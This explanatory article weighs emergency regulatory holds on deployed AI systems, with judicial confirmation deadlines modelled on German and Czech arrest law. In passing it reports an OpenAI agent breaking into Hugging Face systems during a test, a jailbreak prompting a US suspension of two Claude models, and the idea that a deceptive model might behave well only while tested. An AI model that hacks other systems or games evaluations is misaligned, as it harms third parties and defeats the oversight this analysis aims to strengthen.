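# Provisional holds on AI systems with a fixed deadline for a judge to confirm or lift them

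## What a provisional hold is and what a judge's deadline adds

A provisional hold is a temporary order that stops or restricts a deployed AI system before anyone has finally decided whether the system is unlawful or dangerous. A regulator needs this power when it has incomplete evidence that a running system could do serious harm. Waiting for proof leaves the system running, but acting at once cuts off everyone who relies on it, perhaps for nothing. Criminal procedure has long dealt with a similar problem by letting police hold a suspect immediately on their own authority, but requiring a judge to take over the decision within a fixed number of hours. The same arrangement for AI would let the regulator's order take effect at once and require an independent judge to confirm or lift it by a deadline. A judge who confirms a hold rules that it may continue for a stated time and on stated grounds.

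On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic judged the flaws exposed by the jailbreak to be minor and already known, but it complied and shut both models off for all customers. This is Anthropic's own account, and the officials may have known more than they told the company, so an outsider could not tell that day who was right. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration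 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the department had reviewed the concerns and lifted the limits. The department that imposed the restriction therefore also decided when it should end. Under a judge's deadline, a judge would have to confirm or lift the restriction by a fixed date.

### What a regulator can hold

An AI system counts as deployed once people outside the developer's own testing can use it, so a power over deployed systems would miss some dangerous ones. For example, it would not have covered a July 2026 test in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described the test as an internal evaluation, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that one of the models behind the agent was still unreleased.

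*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers should respond to incidents, gives several reasons why some dangers will surface only after release, even if regulators examine every system beforehand. Testing methods are immature, and a test cannot reproduce every attacker or every other system that a model will meet. A deceptive model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Users also find ways to get more out of a model after release, by connecting it to tools or writing better prompts. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company merely raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government.

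The company in that scenario does not shut its model down. It restores the old hourly limit and exempts customers it has already identified as safety-critical, such as emergency services. A regulator's hold could be equally narrow. The possible forms include:

- blocking all access to the system, and to earlier versions too if nobody knows whether they share the fault;
- switching off one function, such as web browsing or the ability to run tasks without supervision;
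- barring certain users, or the users in one country, while others keep their access;
- capping how much anyone may use the system;
- freezing a version, so that the developer may keep running it but may not release an update until the hold ends.

Freezing a system also helps the court. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Springlex (2024), covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". If the developer keeps changing a system, the judge may rule on evidence about a version that no longer runs.

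Some of the measures in *Deployment Corrections* go too far to count as holds. The most drastic is decommissioning, which can include deleting a model's data or physically destroying equipment. A provisional order has to leave the system able to resume, as disconnecting a model does, because a judge cannot bring back a model once the firm has erased its only copy. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, a firm under an emergency order would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

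The harm from a mistaken hold depends on the form the hold takes. *Deployment Corrections* warns that a full shutdown can break products that other firms have built on a model, and that in some industries this could cause deaths or large economic losses. The paper contrasts this with two early withdrawals by developers. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. Withdrawing a model with millions of daily users could disrupt far more people.

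However, narrow orders can be hard to carry out as written. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Switching off a single ability can also fail. A developer can cleanly disconnect a separate tool, but further training often only steers a model away from dangerous answers and leaves the underlying ability in place. A judge reviewing a hold therefore needs to know what the order does in practice as well as what it prohibits.

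### Four choices in the law

Any law on provisional holds has to specify who may order one and on what evidence, whether a judge acts before or after the order, how long the authority and the judge each have, and what happens if the judge does not rule in time.

A specialist regulator or a senior government official can be given the power to order a hold. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, may prohibit or restrict a system on their own market. The American bill would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A California state report announced in November recommends that the state itself be able to order an immediate shutdown in an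 emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

A legislature can require evidence that harm has already happened, or accept a well-founded suspicion that it will. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says the American bill's triggers include a loss of control over the system and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A court can easily check figures like these, but a regulator that has to wait for them can act only after serious harm has occurred. A loss of control can come earlier but is harder to define.

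Police can arrest a person on reasonable suspicion. The European Court of Human Rights explains this standard in its 2025 guide to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty. Police need facts that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed an offence. Evidence they gather later may strengthen the suspicion, but it cannot be the only basis for the detention. In terrorism cases, the state may keep its sources confidential, but it may not stretch "reasonable suspicion" so far that the protection becomes meaningless. A comparable rule could let a regulator protect the source of secret intelligence about an AI model but still require it to show the judge some facts.

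Legislators must also decide whether a court reviews a hold before or after it takes effect. In an order-first procedure, the regulator's order takes effect at once and a court reviews it afterwards, so the public bears the risk that a harmless system is shut down for a while. In a court-first procedure, the regulator needs a court's permission before the system stops, so the public bears the risk that a dangerous system keeps running until a judge is ready. Legislators can also combine the two by requiring a judge's permission first, given after hearing only one side, and a hearing with both sides afterwards. The German statutes in the University of Nottingham's *Fair trial standards*, a collection of national laws, allow a court to order detention without first hearing the suspect if a hearing would defeat the purpose. Police who arrest someone on such a warrant must still bring the person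 before the court, which has to examine them no later than the following day.

Legal time limits are easy to misread because they can bind different parties. The full design needs one limit on the authority and another on the judge, because prompt filing by the regulator achieves little if the court can then take weeks. The University of Nottingham's *Rights during investigation* records that the Czech constitution sets both, giving the authority 48 hours and then the judge 24. The *AI Kill Switch Act* also contains a 48-hour limit, but it binds the firm, which has that long to ask the Secretary to reconsider. PolicyRisk adds that the Secretary would then have five days to answer and that the firm could seek court review within 60 days. The EU AI Act has a 24-hour limit that applies to police use of AI, not to stopping AI. Police who urgently start using live biometric identification, such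 as face recognition in public places, must request authorisation within that time.

If the deadline passes without a ruling, the hold can either lapse automatically or stay in force until somebody acts. Under either rule, the hold ends or continues without a judge having considered it. The law must also specify whether the regulator may issue successive holds on the same facts, because doing so would let the regulator extend a hold past any deadline.

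### Automatic review and review on application

Court review of a hold can begin in two ways. Under automatic review, the authority must bring the case to a judge whether or not the affected party objects. Under review on application, a judge examines the hold only if that party challenges it.

European human rights law requires automatic review for people arrested on suspicion of a crime. The European Court of Human Rights holds that the first hearing may not depend on a request from the detained person. A separate paragraph of Article 5 gives detainees the right to bring their own proceedings, which the Court treats as an additional safeguard. The Court's main practical reason for requiring automatic review is that the people who most need a judge may be unable to ask for one, such as those who have been mistreated by the police, are mentally frail or do not speak the court's language.

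A large AI developer has none of these troubles. It can have lawyers at the courthouse within the hour, so this reason for automatic review applies poorly to it. Fear of the regulator is a more relevant reason, because a developer deals with the same officials again and again. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had spent weeks testing the model's safeguards with the US government, and a firm in that position may well prefer a quiet negotiation to a lawsuit, even when it believes the order is wrong. In its June statement, the company openly disagreed with the directive, called it a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access, but it announced no lawsuit. Fear need not have been the reason, since a firm may simply expect talks to be faster. Whatever the reason, if review depends on an application, the order goes untested when the firm does not apply. With automatic review, the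 firm does not have to accuse anyone, because the regulator has to go to court anyway.

The Court's other reason for automatic review is to make sure that someone independent examines every use of the power, whether or not the detainee is in a weak position. A Council of Europe paper on Article 5 accordingly classes prompt and automatic control as an obligation of the state and lists it alongside the individual's rights. This reason may be the stronger one for AI, because a hold also affects customers who took no part in the dispute and whose interests may differ from the developer's.

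Review on application can still be fast and fairly open. Ireland's constitution, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces it in *Ret til frihed og sikkerhed*, requires the High Court to enquire "forthwith" into any complaint that someone is being unlawfully detained, and another person may complain on the detainee's behalf. A comparable rule for AI could let a hospital or software company that depends on a model challenge the hold when the developer does not. Review on application also spares the courts undisputed cases, such as when the developer agrees that the fault is real and repairs it the same afternoon. That saving is reasonable, though outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer agreed freely or under pressure.

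A judge's review is of little use if the judge has no power to decide the case. The European Court of Human Rights requires the reviewing official to be independent of the executive, hear the detained person, weigh the circumstances for and against detention, and be able to issue a binding order for release. The first step under the American bill is a request to the Secretary who issued the order, which does not meet the independence requirement however quickly the Secretary answers.

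### Police custody and pre-trial detention

Comparisons between AI holds and arrest often confuse police custody with pre-trial detention, which the law treats separately. Police custody is the short period after an arrest and before a judge's first decision, and the limits counted in hours or days apply to this period. Pre-trial detention, which German law calls remand detention, begins only when a judge orders it and can last for months while the criminal case continues.

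German law treats the two periods very differently. The police may not hold anyone on their own authority beyond the end of the day after the arrest. By then the suspect must have come before a judge, who either issues a written warrant with reasons or orders release. If the judge issues the warrant, the short limit no longer applies and other rules govern the detention. The provisions in the University of Nottingham's collection let the accused apply for a review of the detention. Remand for the same offence may exceed six months before judgment only if the investigation is unusually difficult or extensive, or for some other important reason. A higher court must examine whether this condition is met, and must do so again at least every three months.

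The European Court of Human Rights makes the same distinction between the wait for a first hearing and the pre-trial detention that follows. It considers a wait of more than four days too long on its face, and a shorter one can also violate the Convention if nothing prevented an earlier hearing. The Court sets no fixed limit on pre-trial detention and asks whether its length is reasonable on the facts of the case.

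A 72-hour limit on AI holds would therefore cap how long a system can be off without a judge's approval. A judge who found the evidence convincing could keep it off for much longer, and the law would need separate rules for that extended suspension, including an end date and further reviews.

The Court is also stricter when police detain someone to prevent an offence, outside any criminal case. It then expects release before a hearing to be a matter of "hours rather than days". A hold on an AI system usually resembles prevention more than the investigation of a past crime. If the comparison with detention is sound, the stricter standard may be the better model, although a court may need more than a few hours to understand the technical evidence.

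### Where parts of the design already exist

The full design is a proposal, and no AI law in force appears to contain all of it. Its parts are scattered across several legal systems:

- Germany requires a judge's decision soon after an arrest and names the end of the next day as the outer limit for police custody.
- The Czech Republic divides the time between the police and the judge.
- Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT itself, while Ireland's went to court over X's chatbot Grok.
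- The EU AI Act lets a national authority's provisional measures stand if nobody objects.
- The American order of June 2026 took two Claude models offline before any public finding against them.
- Proposals in the United States since then divide over whether officials should shut a system down first or ask a court first.
- American securities, aviation and driverless-car laws set fixed limits for suspensions or for their review, in industries where a wrongful stop is also expensive.

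## Germany: a judge by the end of the next day

Article 104 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, protects anyone the state locks up, including criminal suspects, psychiatric patients and foreigners awaiting deportation. Its first paragraph lets the state restrict a person's liberty only under a formal law, meaning one that a parliament has passed, and only by the procedure in that law. The second paragraph, in the translation in the University of Nottingham's collection, contains the general rules on judges and timing:

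- Only a judge may decide whether a deprivation of liberty is permissible and whether it may continue.
- If the authorities detain someone without a judge's order, they must obtain a judge's decision "without delay".
- The police may hold nobody on their own authority past the end of the day after the arrest.

The third paragraph applies the same next-day limit to the first hearing of people held on suspicion of a crime. The judge must tell them the reasons for the arrest, question them and hear their objections, then without delay either issue a written warrant or release them. The judge cannot hold a suspect without a warrant while the police look for better evidence.

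In Germany, a judge must normally order a detention before it begins. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) restated this rule in *2 BvR 330/22* (2025), a decision on deportation custody. A later decision is enough only if waiting for the judge would have defeated the lawful purpose of the detention. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2022) had already held that a planned arrest requires a judge's order, in the case of a foreigner whom the immigration authority had detained on its own order.

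If a law on provisional holds for AI systems followed Article 104 closely, a regulator would therefore ordinarily need a judge's approval before suspending a model. A regulator that had spent weeks preparing a suspension, for example, would have to go to court first. It could issue the order before going to a judge only when the danger was too urgent to wait.

### From arrest to warrant

The Code of Criminal Procedure sets out the steps for applying the constitutional rules. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of K.-F. v. Germany* (1997) reproduces the Code's main sections as they stood in the 1990s, and the 2024 text has the same next-day limit.

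Section 127 creates two powers of provisional arrest. Anyone may arrest a person caught committing an offence or pursued straight after it, if the person seems about to flee or nobody can immediately establish who they are. Police officers and prosecutors may also arrest someone without a warrant when there is imminent danger, if the case meets the conditions for a warrant.

Section 112 sets those conditions. There must be a strong suspicion that the person committed the offence, a higher bar than the reasonable suspicion the European Convention requires for an arrest. There must also be a specific ground for detention: the suspect is on the run or in hiding, may abscond, or seems likely to destroy evidence or influence witnesses. Detention must be proportionate to the seriousness of the case and the likely sentence.

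An officer who uses the emergency power must therefore apply the same test that the judge will apply a day later. The emergency excuses the lack of a warrant but does not lower the standard of evidence. Legislators could write the same rule for AI holds, or they could let the regulator act on weaker evidence than the judge would require. The second option would allow faster action, but judges would probably lift more holds.

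After the arrest, the police must promptly give the suspect a written notice, in a language the suspect understands, of their rights, including the right to remain silent and to consult a lawyer before the hearing. Section 128 then requires the police either to release the suspect or to bring them before a local court judge immediately, and no later than the day after the arrest. Section 115, which covers suspects arrested on an existing warrant, describes the hearing. The judge points out the incriminating circumstances, and the suspect may dispute them and present facts in their favour.

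A hearing this soon is easier to hold in a simple case. In deportation cases, German courts require the authority to give the detainee a copy of its application before the hearing, with enough time to answer it, as Riemer, Rau and Schalast explain in *Judicial review of the detention order* (2026). The authority may hand over a simple application just before the hearing, but may have to provide a complicated one earlier. An application to keep an AI model offline could contain pages of technical test results, so a developer might need more than a few hours to prepare a useful reply.

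### Counting the hours

Police custody can last until the end of the day after the arrest, so the maximum length depends on the time of the arrest. An arrest at 00:05 leaves 47 hours and 55 minutes, one at noon leaves 36 hours, and one at 23:55 leaves 24 hours and 5 minutes.

An arrest at five past midnight on Tuesday therefore has a limit almost a full day longer than one at five to midnight on Monday, so an authority that can choose when to act could gain that time by waiting ten minutes. This matters more for AI holds than for most arrests, because a regulator can often decide exactly when to send an order. A limit counted in hours from the order, like the Czech one, removes the advantage of waiting. The German method makes it clear to everyone when the limit ends, and it always leaves at least one full day in which a court can sit.

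Article 104 sets no separate time limit for the judge. The Constitutional Court describes the end of the day after the arrest as the latest a person can be held without a judge's decision. On that reading, the police and the judge share one period, and the judge has to decide quickly if the police use most of it.

### The stricter duty to act without delay

Police who bring a detainee before a judge just before the end of the next day meet the deadline but may still violate the constitution, because the duty to obtain a decision without delay applies from the start of the detention. The Bundesverfassungsgericht interprets this duty as forbidding any delay without an objective justification. It accepts time lost to a long journey, transport problems, registration and record-keeping, or the detainee's resistance. The authorities must seek a decision promptly even if they expect to release the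 person before the deadline.

Suppose the police arrest a man at 00:05 and a judge could hear him at ten that morning. The hearing should take place at ten unless there is a good reason to wait, even though the outer limit is still 38 hours away at that point.

The English summary of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's 2011 decision 1 BvR 47/05 describes detentions that ended long before the limit at the end of the next day. About 100 people had illegally entered a property, planning to live there and park construction trailers on it. The applicants showed the police valid identity papers, but officers took them to a police station and then to police headquarters, and locked them in separate cells. The police held one applicant there for more than five hours and another for more than eight, in order to take two or three photographs of each.

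The Constitutional Court held that locking someone alone in a cell for hours was a deprivation of liberty, which the lower courts had denied. They should therefore have considered whether the police needed a judge's decision and what the police had done to obtain one. The lower courts had explained the long wait by the number of people the police had to process. The Constitutional Court accepted that a large number of cases can justify a moderate wait, at least for sufficiently serious crimes, but not hours in a cell for a few simple photographs. It suggested that officers might have photographed people at the property as they led them out.

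A much shorter measure can also require a judge. Under the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 24 July 2018* (2018), strapping a psychiatric patient down at five or seven points of the body is a separate deprivation of liberty if it lasts longer than about half an hour. An existing court order confining the patient to the hospital does not cover it. The same principle would be useful for AI holds that expand in stages. If a judge had confirmed an order switching off a model's web browsing, the regulator could not treat that ruling as permission to shut down the whole model.

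In August 2025 the Constitutional Court issued several decisions on people the authorities had detained before deportation. According to Riemer and colleagues, the Court found the arrests unconstitutional because no judge had authorised them beforehand, and in one case the authorities had also failed to obtain a prompt decision afterwards. The Court held that the lack of a prior order was not trivial even if a judge issued one shortly after the arrest, however short the delay. These were immigration cases, but the Court was interpreting the same paragraph of Article 104 that limits police custody.

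This makes the German rule stricter than a simple deadline. A judge who approves a detention on Saturday can authorise it only from then on, not retroactively for Friday. If a legislature adopted this rule for AI, a developer could challenge the first hours of a hold even if a judge later confirmed the rest.

### Keeping a judge within reach

The decision in 2 BvR 330/22 concerned an Eritrean man whom Germany wanted to transfer to Italy, the country responsible for his asylum claim. After five failed attempts, the authorities took him into custody on the morning of Friday 5 April 2019. He resisted another attempt to deport him at about 12:30. That day the regional authority ordered provisional custody and arranged a hearing for Saturday, at which the judge ordered detention until 17 May.

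The Saturday hearing fell within the outer limit, which ran until midnight that night. The man still challenged the part of his custody between 15:00 on Friday and the judge's order. The local court replied that the authority could have applied only during business hours, which ended at 15:00 on Fridays, and the regional court upheld the local court's decision.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht rejected this reasoning, noting that judges have no generally fixed working hours. The state must organise its courts so that a competent judge is available during the day, which the Court defines as 6:00 to 21:00. Courts must also provide a night service if one is needed more than exceptionally, as may be the case in large cities. The lack of an available judge is therefore not automatically a valid excuse.

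The Court found that the lower courts had failed to establish what the authority had done to reach a judge and what arrangements the local court had made. It did not find that a judge had been available that Friday afternoon. It sent the case back to the local court more than six years after the custody ended.

The man also won because no statute authorized his custody. The authority had relied on a provision that allowed temporary custody to prepare for a different kind of deportation detention. The Constitutional Court refused to extend that provision by analogy, since only the legislature may decide when the state can detain people. Under an equally strict rule, a regulator could not suspend an AI system using a power that parliament had written for another kind of product.

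Any law that gives judges a deadline in hours would need a similar duty to keep them available. Otherwise, a regulator could issue a hold on a Friday afternoon and say that no judge could review it over the weekend because the court was closed. For AI cases, the court might also need a technical expert on call.

### Forty-five minutes too long

German law has a shorter limit for identity checks. Under section 163c, the police may detain a suspect for no more than 12 hours in total to establish the suspect's identity. This rule remains in force, according to a June 2026 case collection from HWR Berlin (2026), a college. The police must also bring the suspect before a judge immediately, unless getting a decision is expected to take longer than the check.

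*K.-F. v. Germany* concerned how strictly the 12-hour limit applies. On the evening of 4 July 1991, a landlady told the police that a couple renting her holiday flat were about to leave without paying the roughly 4,000 marks she said they owed. The police learned that the couple's home address was only a post office box and that the husband, a former lawyer, had previously been investigated for fraud. They arrested both at 21:45 and took them to a police station to check their identities.

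Officers made enquiries through the night and questioned the husband again in the morning. At about 9:25 a prosecutor told the police that he did not intend to have the husband arrested on a warrant. The 12 hours ended at 9:45, but the police did not release the couple until 10:30.

The German government argued that the shorter limit was not decisive because the police had also suspected fraud and feared that the couple would flee. An arrest on those grounds would have allowed custody until the end of the next day. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because the case file did not show that the police had used their emergency power to arrest suspects who meet the conditions for a warrant, or that those conditions existed. Even if they had existed, that ground for custody would have ended at 9:25.

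The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the Court, had earlier excused the delay by seven votes to six. In *H.F. K-F v. Germany* (1996), the majority accepted that practical reasons may justify a modest delay in releasing someone. The police had finished their questioning and telephone calls before 9:45, so only the release was late.

The Court unanimously found a violation. It had tolerated short delays in earlier cases, where no statute had fixed the length of the detention in advance and the authorities needed some time to receive a court's release order and complete the formalities. Here, the police had known the limit from the start, and it was absolute. They had a duty to plan to finish all the work, including recording the man's personal details, within the 12 hours.

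This reasoning applies well to a hold with a fixed deadline, because the regulator knows when its authority will expire and can prepare to lift the order on time. If restoring a large model takes several hours, the regulator and developer should prepare the restart before the deadline. The comparison is weaker if a judge lifts the hold unexpectedly, since nobody can plan for the moment of that ruling.

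Although the Court was strict about time, it awarded K.-F. no damages. It held that the finding of a violation was sufficient compensation, but ordered Germany to pay him 10,000 marks for costs. A German court had already refused to order the prosecution of the responsible officer, because nobody could prove that he knew the limit had passed. A fixed limit makes a violation easy to identify, but a developer that lost millions during an unlawful extension of a hold would also want a right to compensation.

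### After the first ruling

Once a judge issues a warrant, the next limit comes at six months. Section 121 of the Code allows longer remand only if the investigation is difficult or extensive, or if there is some other important reason.

Section 122 makes the higher court's review automatic. The competent court must send the files to a higher regional court if it considers further detention necessary or if the prosecution asks it to. The higher regional court must hear the accused and defence counsel before it decides. The six-month period in section 121 applies to "one and the same offence", so a new warrant on the same facts should not restart it. A similar rule for AI systems would count the total time a system is offline for the same alleged fault, even across successive holds.

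Section 121 contains no express exception for a busy court, so a court that takes longer to reach a case because it has too few judges would have to treat its backlog as an "other important reason". German federal courts have resisted such arguments in cases about other kinds of detention. Riemer and colleagues cite a July 2025 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that administrative errors or organisational shortcomings did not justify deportation detention.

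Deportation cases also give some evidence on how well first rulings protect people, though no comprehensive national statistics exist. Riemer and colleagues report that the lawyer Peter Fahlbusch represented 2,814 detainees between 2001 and November 2025. About half of them (1,430) were detained unlawfully for at least part of the time, for an average of nearly 26 days. A specialist like Fahlbusch may attract unusually strong cases, and groups working in detention centres report lower shares of unlawful detention. But the groups' figures may miss errors, because many detainees have no lawyer and never bring a challenge.

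In many of these cases, the problem was the judge's order itself. Critics say judges often approve detention even though the authority has given too few reasons for it. Appeals can correct the mistake, but they often take longer than the detention, and the authorities may have deported the person before a higher court rules. A deadline for the judge guarantees an early decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the evidence and on whether anyone can challenge it effectively.

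German deportation law has two further safeguards that could help with a confirmed AI hold. The judge's order must state the maximum length of the detention. Administrative guidelines also require the immigration authority to keep checking whether the reasons for detention still apply. If they don't, the authority must immediately suspend the detention for up to a week and ask the court to revoke the order. Under the same arrangement, if a regulator learned on the third day of a month-long hold that the developer had repaired the fault, it would have to restore access at once, without waiting for the next hearing.

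### Urgent surveillance and urgent seizures

Germany also lets officials intercept communications or seize evidence before a judge approves. Both procedures use a three-day period, but missing it has different consequences in each.

A court must normally authorise telecommunications surveillance in advance. In urgent cases, a prosecutor may issue the order, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three working days, according to a legal overview by the Global Network Initiative (2017). This rule was formerly in section 100b of the Code. Section 100e now governs the procedure (Heinrich and Reinbacher, 2025, teaching materials) and keeps the three-day deadline.

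An older English text of the Code on Legislationline, an online collection of laws, contains the same rule for urgent orders to match personal data held in different databases. It also requires the prosecutor to request confirmation without delay, so, as with police custody, the prosecutor cannot wait for the outer limit. Unlike the custody limit, a limit in working days excludes Sundays and public holidays.

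Section 98 gives officials who make a seizure without a judge three days to ask for confirmation. In the version that the European Court of Human Rights reproduces, they must ask if neither the affected person nor an adult relative was present, or if one of them expressly objected. The affected person may also apply to a judge at any time. In the 2024 translation in CJAD's *Germany Criminal Procedure Code*, the neighbouring section 95a still mentions a three-day period for asking a court to confirm a seizure.

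Section 98 gives officials three days to apply to the court, but the court can rule after that. A late application does not end the seizure. *BGH StB 5/23* (2023), a Federal Court of Justice decision, concerned a man whose home police had searched on 7 December 2022 while investigating a suspected plot to overthrow the state. They took 29 items, including computers and a smartphone, and a judge confirmed four weeks later, on 4 January 2023, that they could provisionally keep them. The man argued that the authorities had missed the three-day deadline.

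The Court held that the period did not apply to this procedure, in which officers had provisionally taken the items to examine them for evidence. It added that even an ordinary seizure would remain valid if officials missed the deadline, because section 98 only sets out what they should normally do. The Court did not need this second point to decide the case, but it cited three legal commentaries that support it.

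Secrecy may explain part of the difference. People under surveillance usually do not know about it and cannot ask a judge to stop it, so a prosecutor's order needs to end automatically. Someone whose computer the police have seized usually knows and can apply to a court. If seizures ended automatically, the police might also have to return evidence that the owner could then destroy.

A developer would know about a hold on its AI system, as the owner of a seized computer does, but its customers would be without access for as long as the hold lasted. If a law gave the regulator three days to go to court without specifying what happens if it misses the deadline, judges might treat the limit as the Federal Court of Justice treats section 98 and leave the system offline. A legislature that wants the hold to lapse has to write that into the law, as Germany did for surveillance.

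## The Czech Republic: 48 hours for the police and 24 for the judge

Czech law sets separate time limits for the police and the judge, whereas in Germany they share one period that runs out at the end of the day after the arrest. The Czech rule is in Article 8(3) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms, which has constitutional rank. In the University of Nottingham's English text, the authorities must immediately tell a detained suspect the grounds for the detention and question them. Within 48 hours they must either release the suspect or hand them over to a court. A judge then has 24 hours to question the suspect and order either pre-trial detention or release. A suspect can therefore wait up to 72 hours for a decision, about a day longer than the German maximum.

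Under Article 8(4) of the Czech text in *Listina prav svobod* (1993), the police may arrest an accused person only on a judge's written warrant that gives reasons. They then have 24 hours to deliver the person to the court, and the judge has another 24 hours to hold the hearing and decide. The police probably need less time here because a judge has already seen the evidence.

An AI law could set the same two deadlines. After stopping a model, a regulator would have 24 hours to bring the case to a judge for a hearing with the developer if a judge had approved the stop in advance, and 48 hours if the regulator had acted alone in an emergency.

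When a hospital holds someone without their consent, Article 8(6) requires that the court be notified within 24 hours but gives it seven days to decide. The longer deadline may reflect the need for medical evidence, and a judge reviewing an AI hold would also depend on experts. But a week is a long time for a patient to wait for a ruling, and it would also be long for a hospital or company that relied on the suspended system.

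### What the two limits achieve

The Czech judge's 24 hours begin only when the court receives the suspect, so the police cannot use up the judge's time. Under a single limit of 72 hours, they could deliver a suspect in the seventy-first hour and leave the judge one hour to read the file and hold a hearing. Early delivery also brings the final deadline forward. If the police hand someone over after six hours, the judge must decide by the thirtieth hour.

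Separate limits also make it easier to tell who caused a delay. If a suspect has been in a police cell for 50 hours, the police or the prosecutor is late. If the court received the suspect at hour 30 and has not ruled by hour 55, the court is late. In the German case about the Eritrean man's weekend custody, the lower courts had never established who caused the delay.

The disadvantage is that officials may come to treat 48 hours as the normal time allowed. The Charter's wording is "within forty-eight hours at the latest", so 48 hours is an outer limit, as in Germany. An AI regulator that has a complete file on the first morning should have to submit it to the judge that morning.

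### Why the police limit doubled

The police originally had 24 hours. From the start of 1999, Constitutional Act 162/1998 raised their limit to 48 hours and left the judge's at 24, so the longest total wait rose from 48 hours to 72. Legislationline's *Constitution of the Czech Republic* (1992) still prints the old 24-hour police limit in square brackets.

The bill's short title described it as an extension of the time for detaining a person. Parliament probably extended the limit because one day was too short for the work that had to be done before the court received the case. The police had to question the suspect and collect the first evidence, and a prosecutor then had to read it and decide whether to ask for pre-trial detention. The limit for arrests on a warrant stayed at 24 hours, which fits this explanation because much of that work is done before the arrest. But the old limit may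 have been workable, and Parliament may simply have preferred to give the police more time.

Changing the time limit took a constitutional amendment, which is rare. The current text of the Czech National Council's *Charter of Fundamental Rights and Freedoms* (1992) lists only two amending acts, this one and another from 2021. A legislature setting a limit for AI holds will have even less experience than the Czech drafters had, since police had been arresting people for a long time. It could put the limit in an ordinary statute and review it after the first few cases. The risk is that a regulator that misses the deadline once will ask for a longer one when it needs more staff.

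Because the Czech limits are separate, parliament could lengthen one without changing the other. If AI regulators needed three days to document a fault, legislators could give them that time and still require the judge to rule within 24 hours.

### From the police to the prosecutor to the judge

The *Code of Criminal Procedure* (National Assembly of the Czechoslovak Socialist Republic, 1961) sets out the detailed procedure. The Czech Republic inherited the code and has amended it many times. Section 75 covers people already charged, and section 76 covers suspects not yet charged. In both cases the police may detain someone without a judge's order only if the matter is urgent and there is a ground for pre-trial detention, such as a risk of flight.

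The police send their material to a public prosecutor, not directly to the judge, and the prosecutor can order the person's release. Masaryk University's *Soudcovská dotvorba práva*, a set of seminar problems for law students, reproduces the rule from section 77(1) for what happens next. A prosecutor who does not order release, either after reviewing the material or after questioning the person again, must hand the person over to the court within 48 hours of the detention, with a motion for pre-trial detention. The prosecutor attaches the evidence gathered so far.

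Review is therefore automatic, and the prosecutor checks the case before the judge does. The prosecutor can drop a weak case within hours and spare the court a hearing. However, the check uses up part of the 48 hours, and a prosecutor who works closely with the police may not be very critical. In an AI case, the regulator's legal department or a separate government lawyer could do this check.

The judge needs to see the evidence for the suspect as well as the evidence against. Section 2 of the Code obliges the authorities to investigate both sides with equal care, even if nobody asks them to. This matters most at a hearing held within three days, when the defence has had little time to find its own evidence. A similar duty would require an AI regulator to give the judge the tests in which the model behaved safely as well as those in which it failed.

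Under section 77(2), the judge must question the detained person and decide within 24 hours of receiving the prosecutor's motion. Under the Charter, the 24 hours start when the court takes over the person. For an AI hold, receipt of the motion is the better starting point, since nobody physically delivers a model to a court.

If the judge takes longer than 24 hours, the delay is itself a ground for release under section 77, however strong the evidence is. Someone still has to order the release, so the hold does not lapse automatically.

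### Unusual cases

The Masaryk problem shows how even a simple limit can be hard to apply. The police detain a suspect who is seriously ill and take him to hospital. Surgeons operate for eight hours, and another 15 pass before a doctor allows anyone to talk to him. The students must decide whether those 23 hours count towards the 48. If they do, the police have at most 25 hours left; otherwise, nearly three days may pass between the suspect's detention and his reaching a court.

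Article 8(3) contains no exception for illness, which favours counting the hours a detainee is unconscious. There is also a case for pausing the clock, because the police cannot question an unconscious man. An AI regulator could face the same problem if a technical failure kept its experts from examining a suspended model for a day. Pausing the clock could then leave customers without the system for an extra day because of the failure.

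Another dispute concerned a man wanted by a foreign country. A Prague court applied the 24-hour limit for arrests on a warrant and released him. According to *Vydání do ciziny* (2000), a report on the Czech legal news site epravo.cz, the Supreme Court held that the foreign warrant did not trigger that limit. The authorities had 48 hours from the detention to hand the man over to the court, and the judge then had 24 hours to decide after receiving the prosecutor's motion.

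The Code had no provision for holding someone before a judge could consider detention for extradition, as epravo.cz's report explains, so the Supreme Court applied the rules on detained suspects by analogy. Germany's Constitutional Court refused to fill a similar gap this way. The Czech approach at least put a time limit on the man's detention, but it also allowed a detention for which parliament had not written a clear rule. Regulators may receive urgent warnings from other countries about AI models, and a legislature could avoid this kind of dispute by specifying which time limit applies to a hold based on such a warning.

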